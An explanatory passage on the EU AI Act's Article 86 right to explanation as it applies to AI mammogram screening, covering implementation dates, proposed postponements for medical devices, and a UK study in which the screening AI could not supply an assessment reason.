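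Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The explanation must cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, but need not describe the image features the AI used. The right applies to a separate list of uses, such as sorting patients in emergency care, and not to medical devices in general, so a woman whose mammogram was cleared by software would not usually have it.

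Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 was to apply from August 2026 and the requirements for AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the device requirements until August 2028 at the latest. A month later it proposed that most of these requirements no longer apply directly to medical devices. Neither the original text nor these proposals would require a manufacturer to identify the features its classifier uses.

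When Kelly and colleagues did their study, Britain's national screening software required staff to enter an "assessment reason" for every woman recalled. The AI could not supply one, and the researchers concluded that the screening service would have to change its software and guidelines before using the AI.
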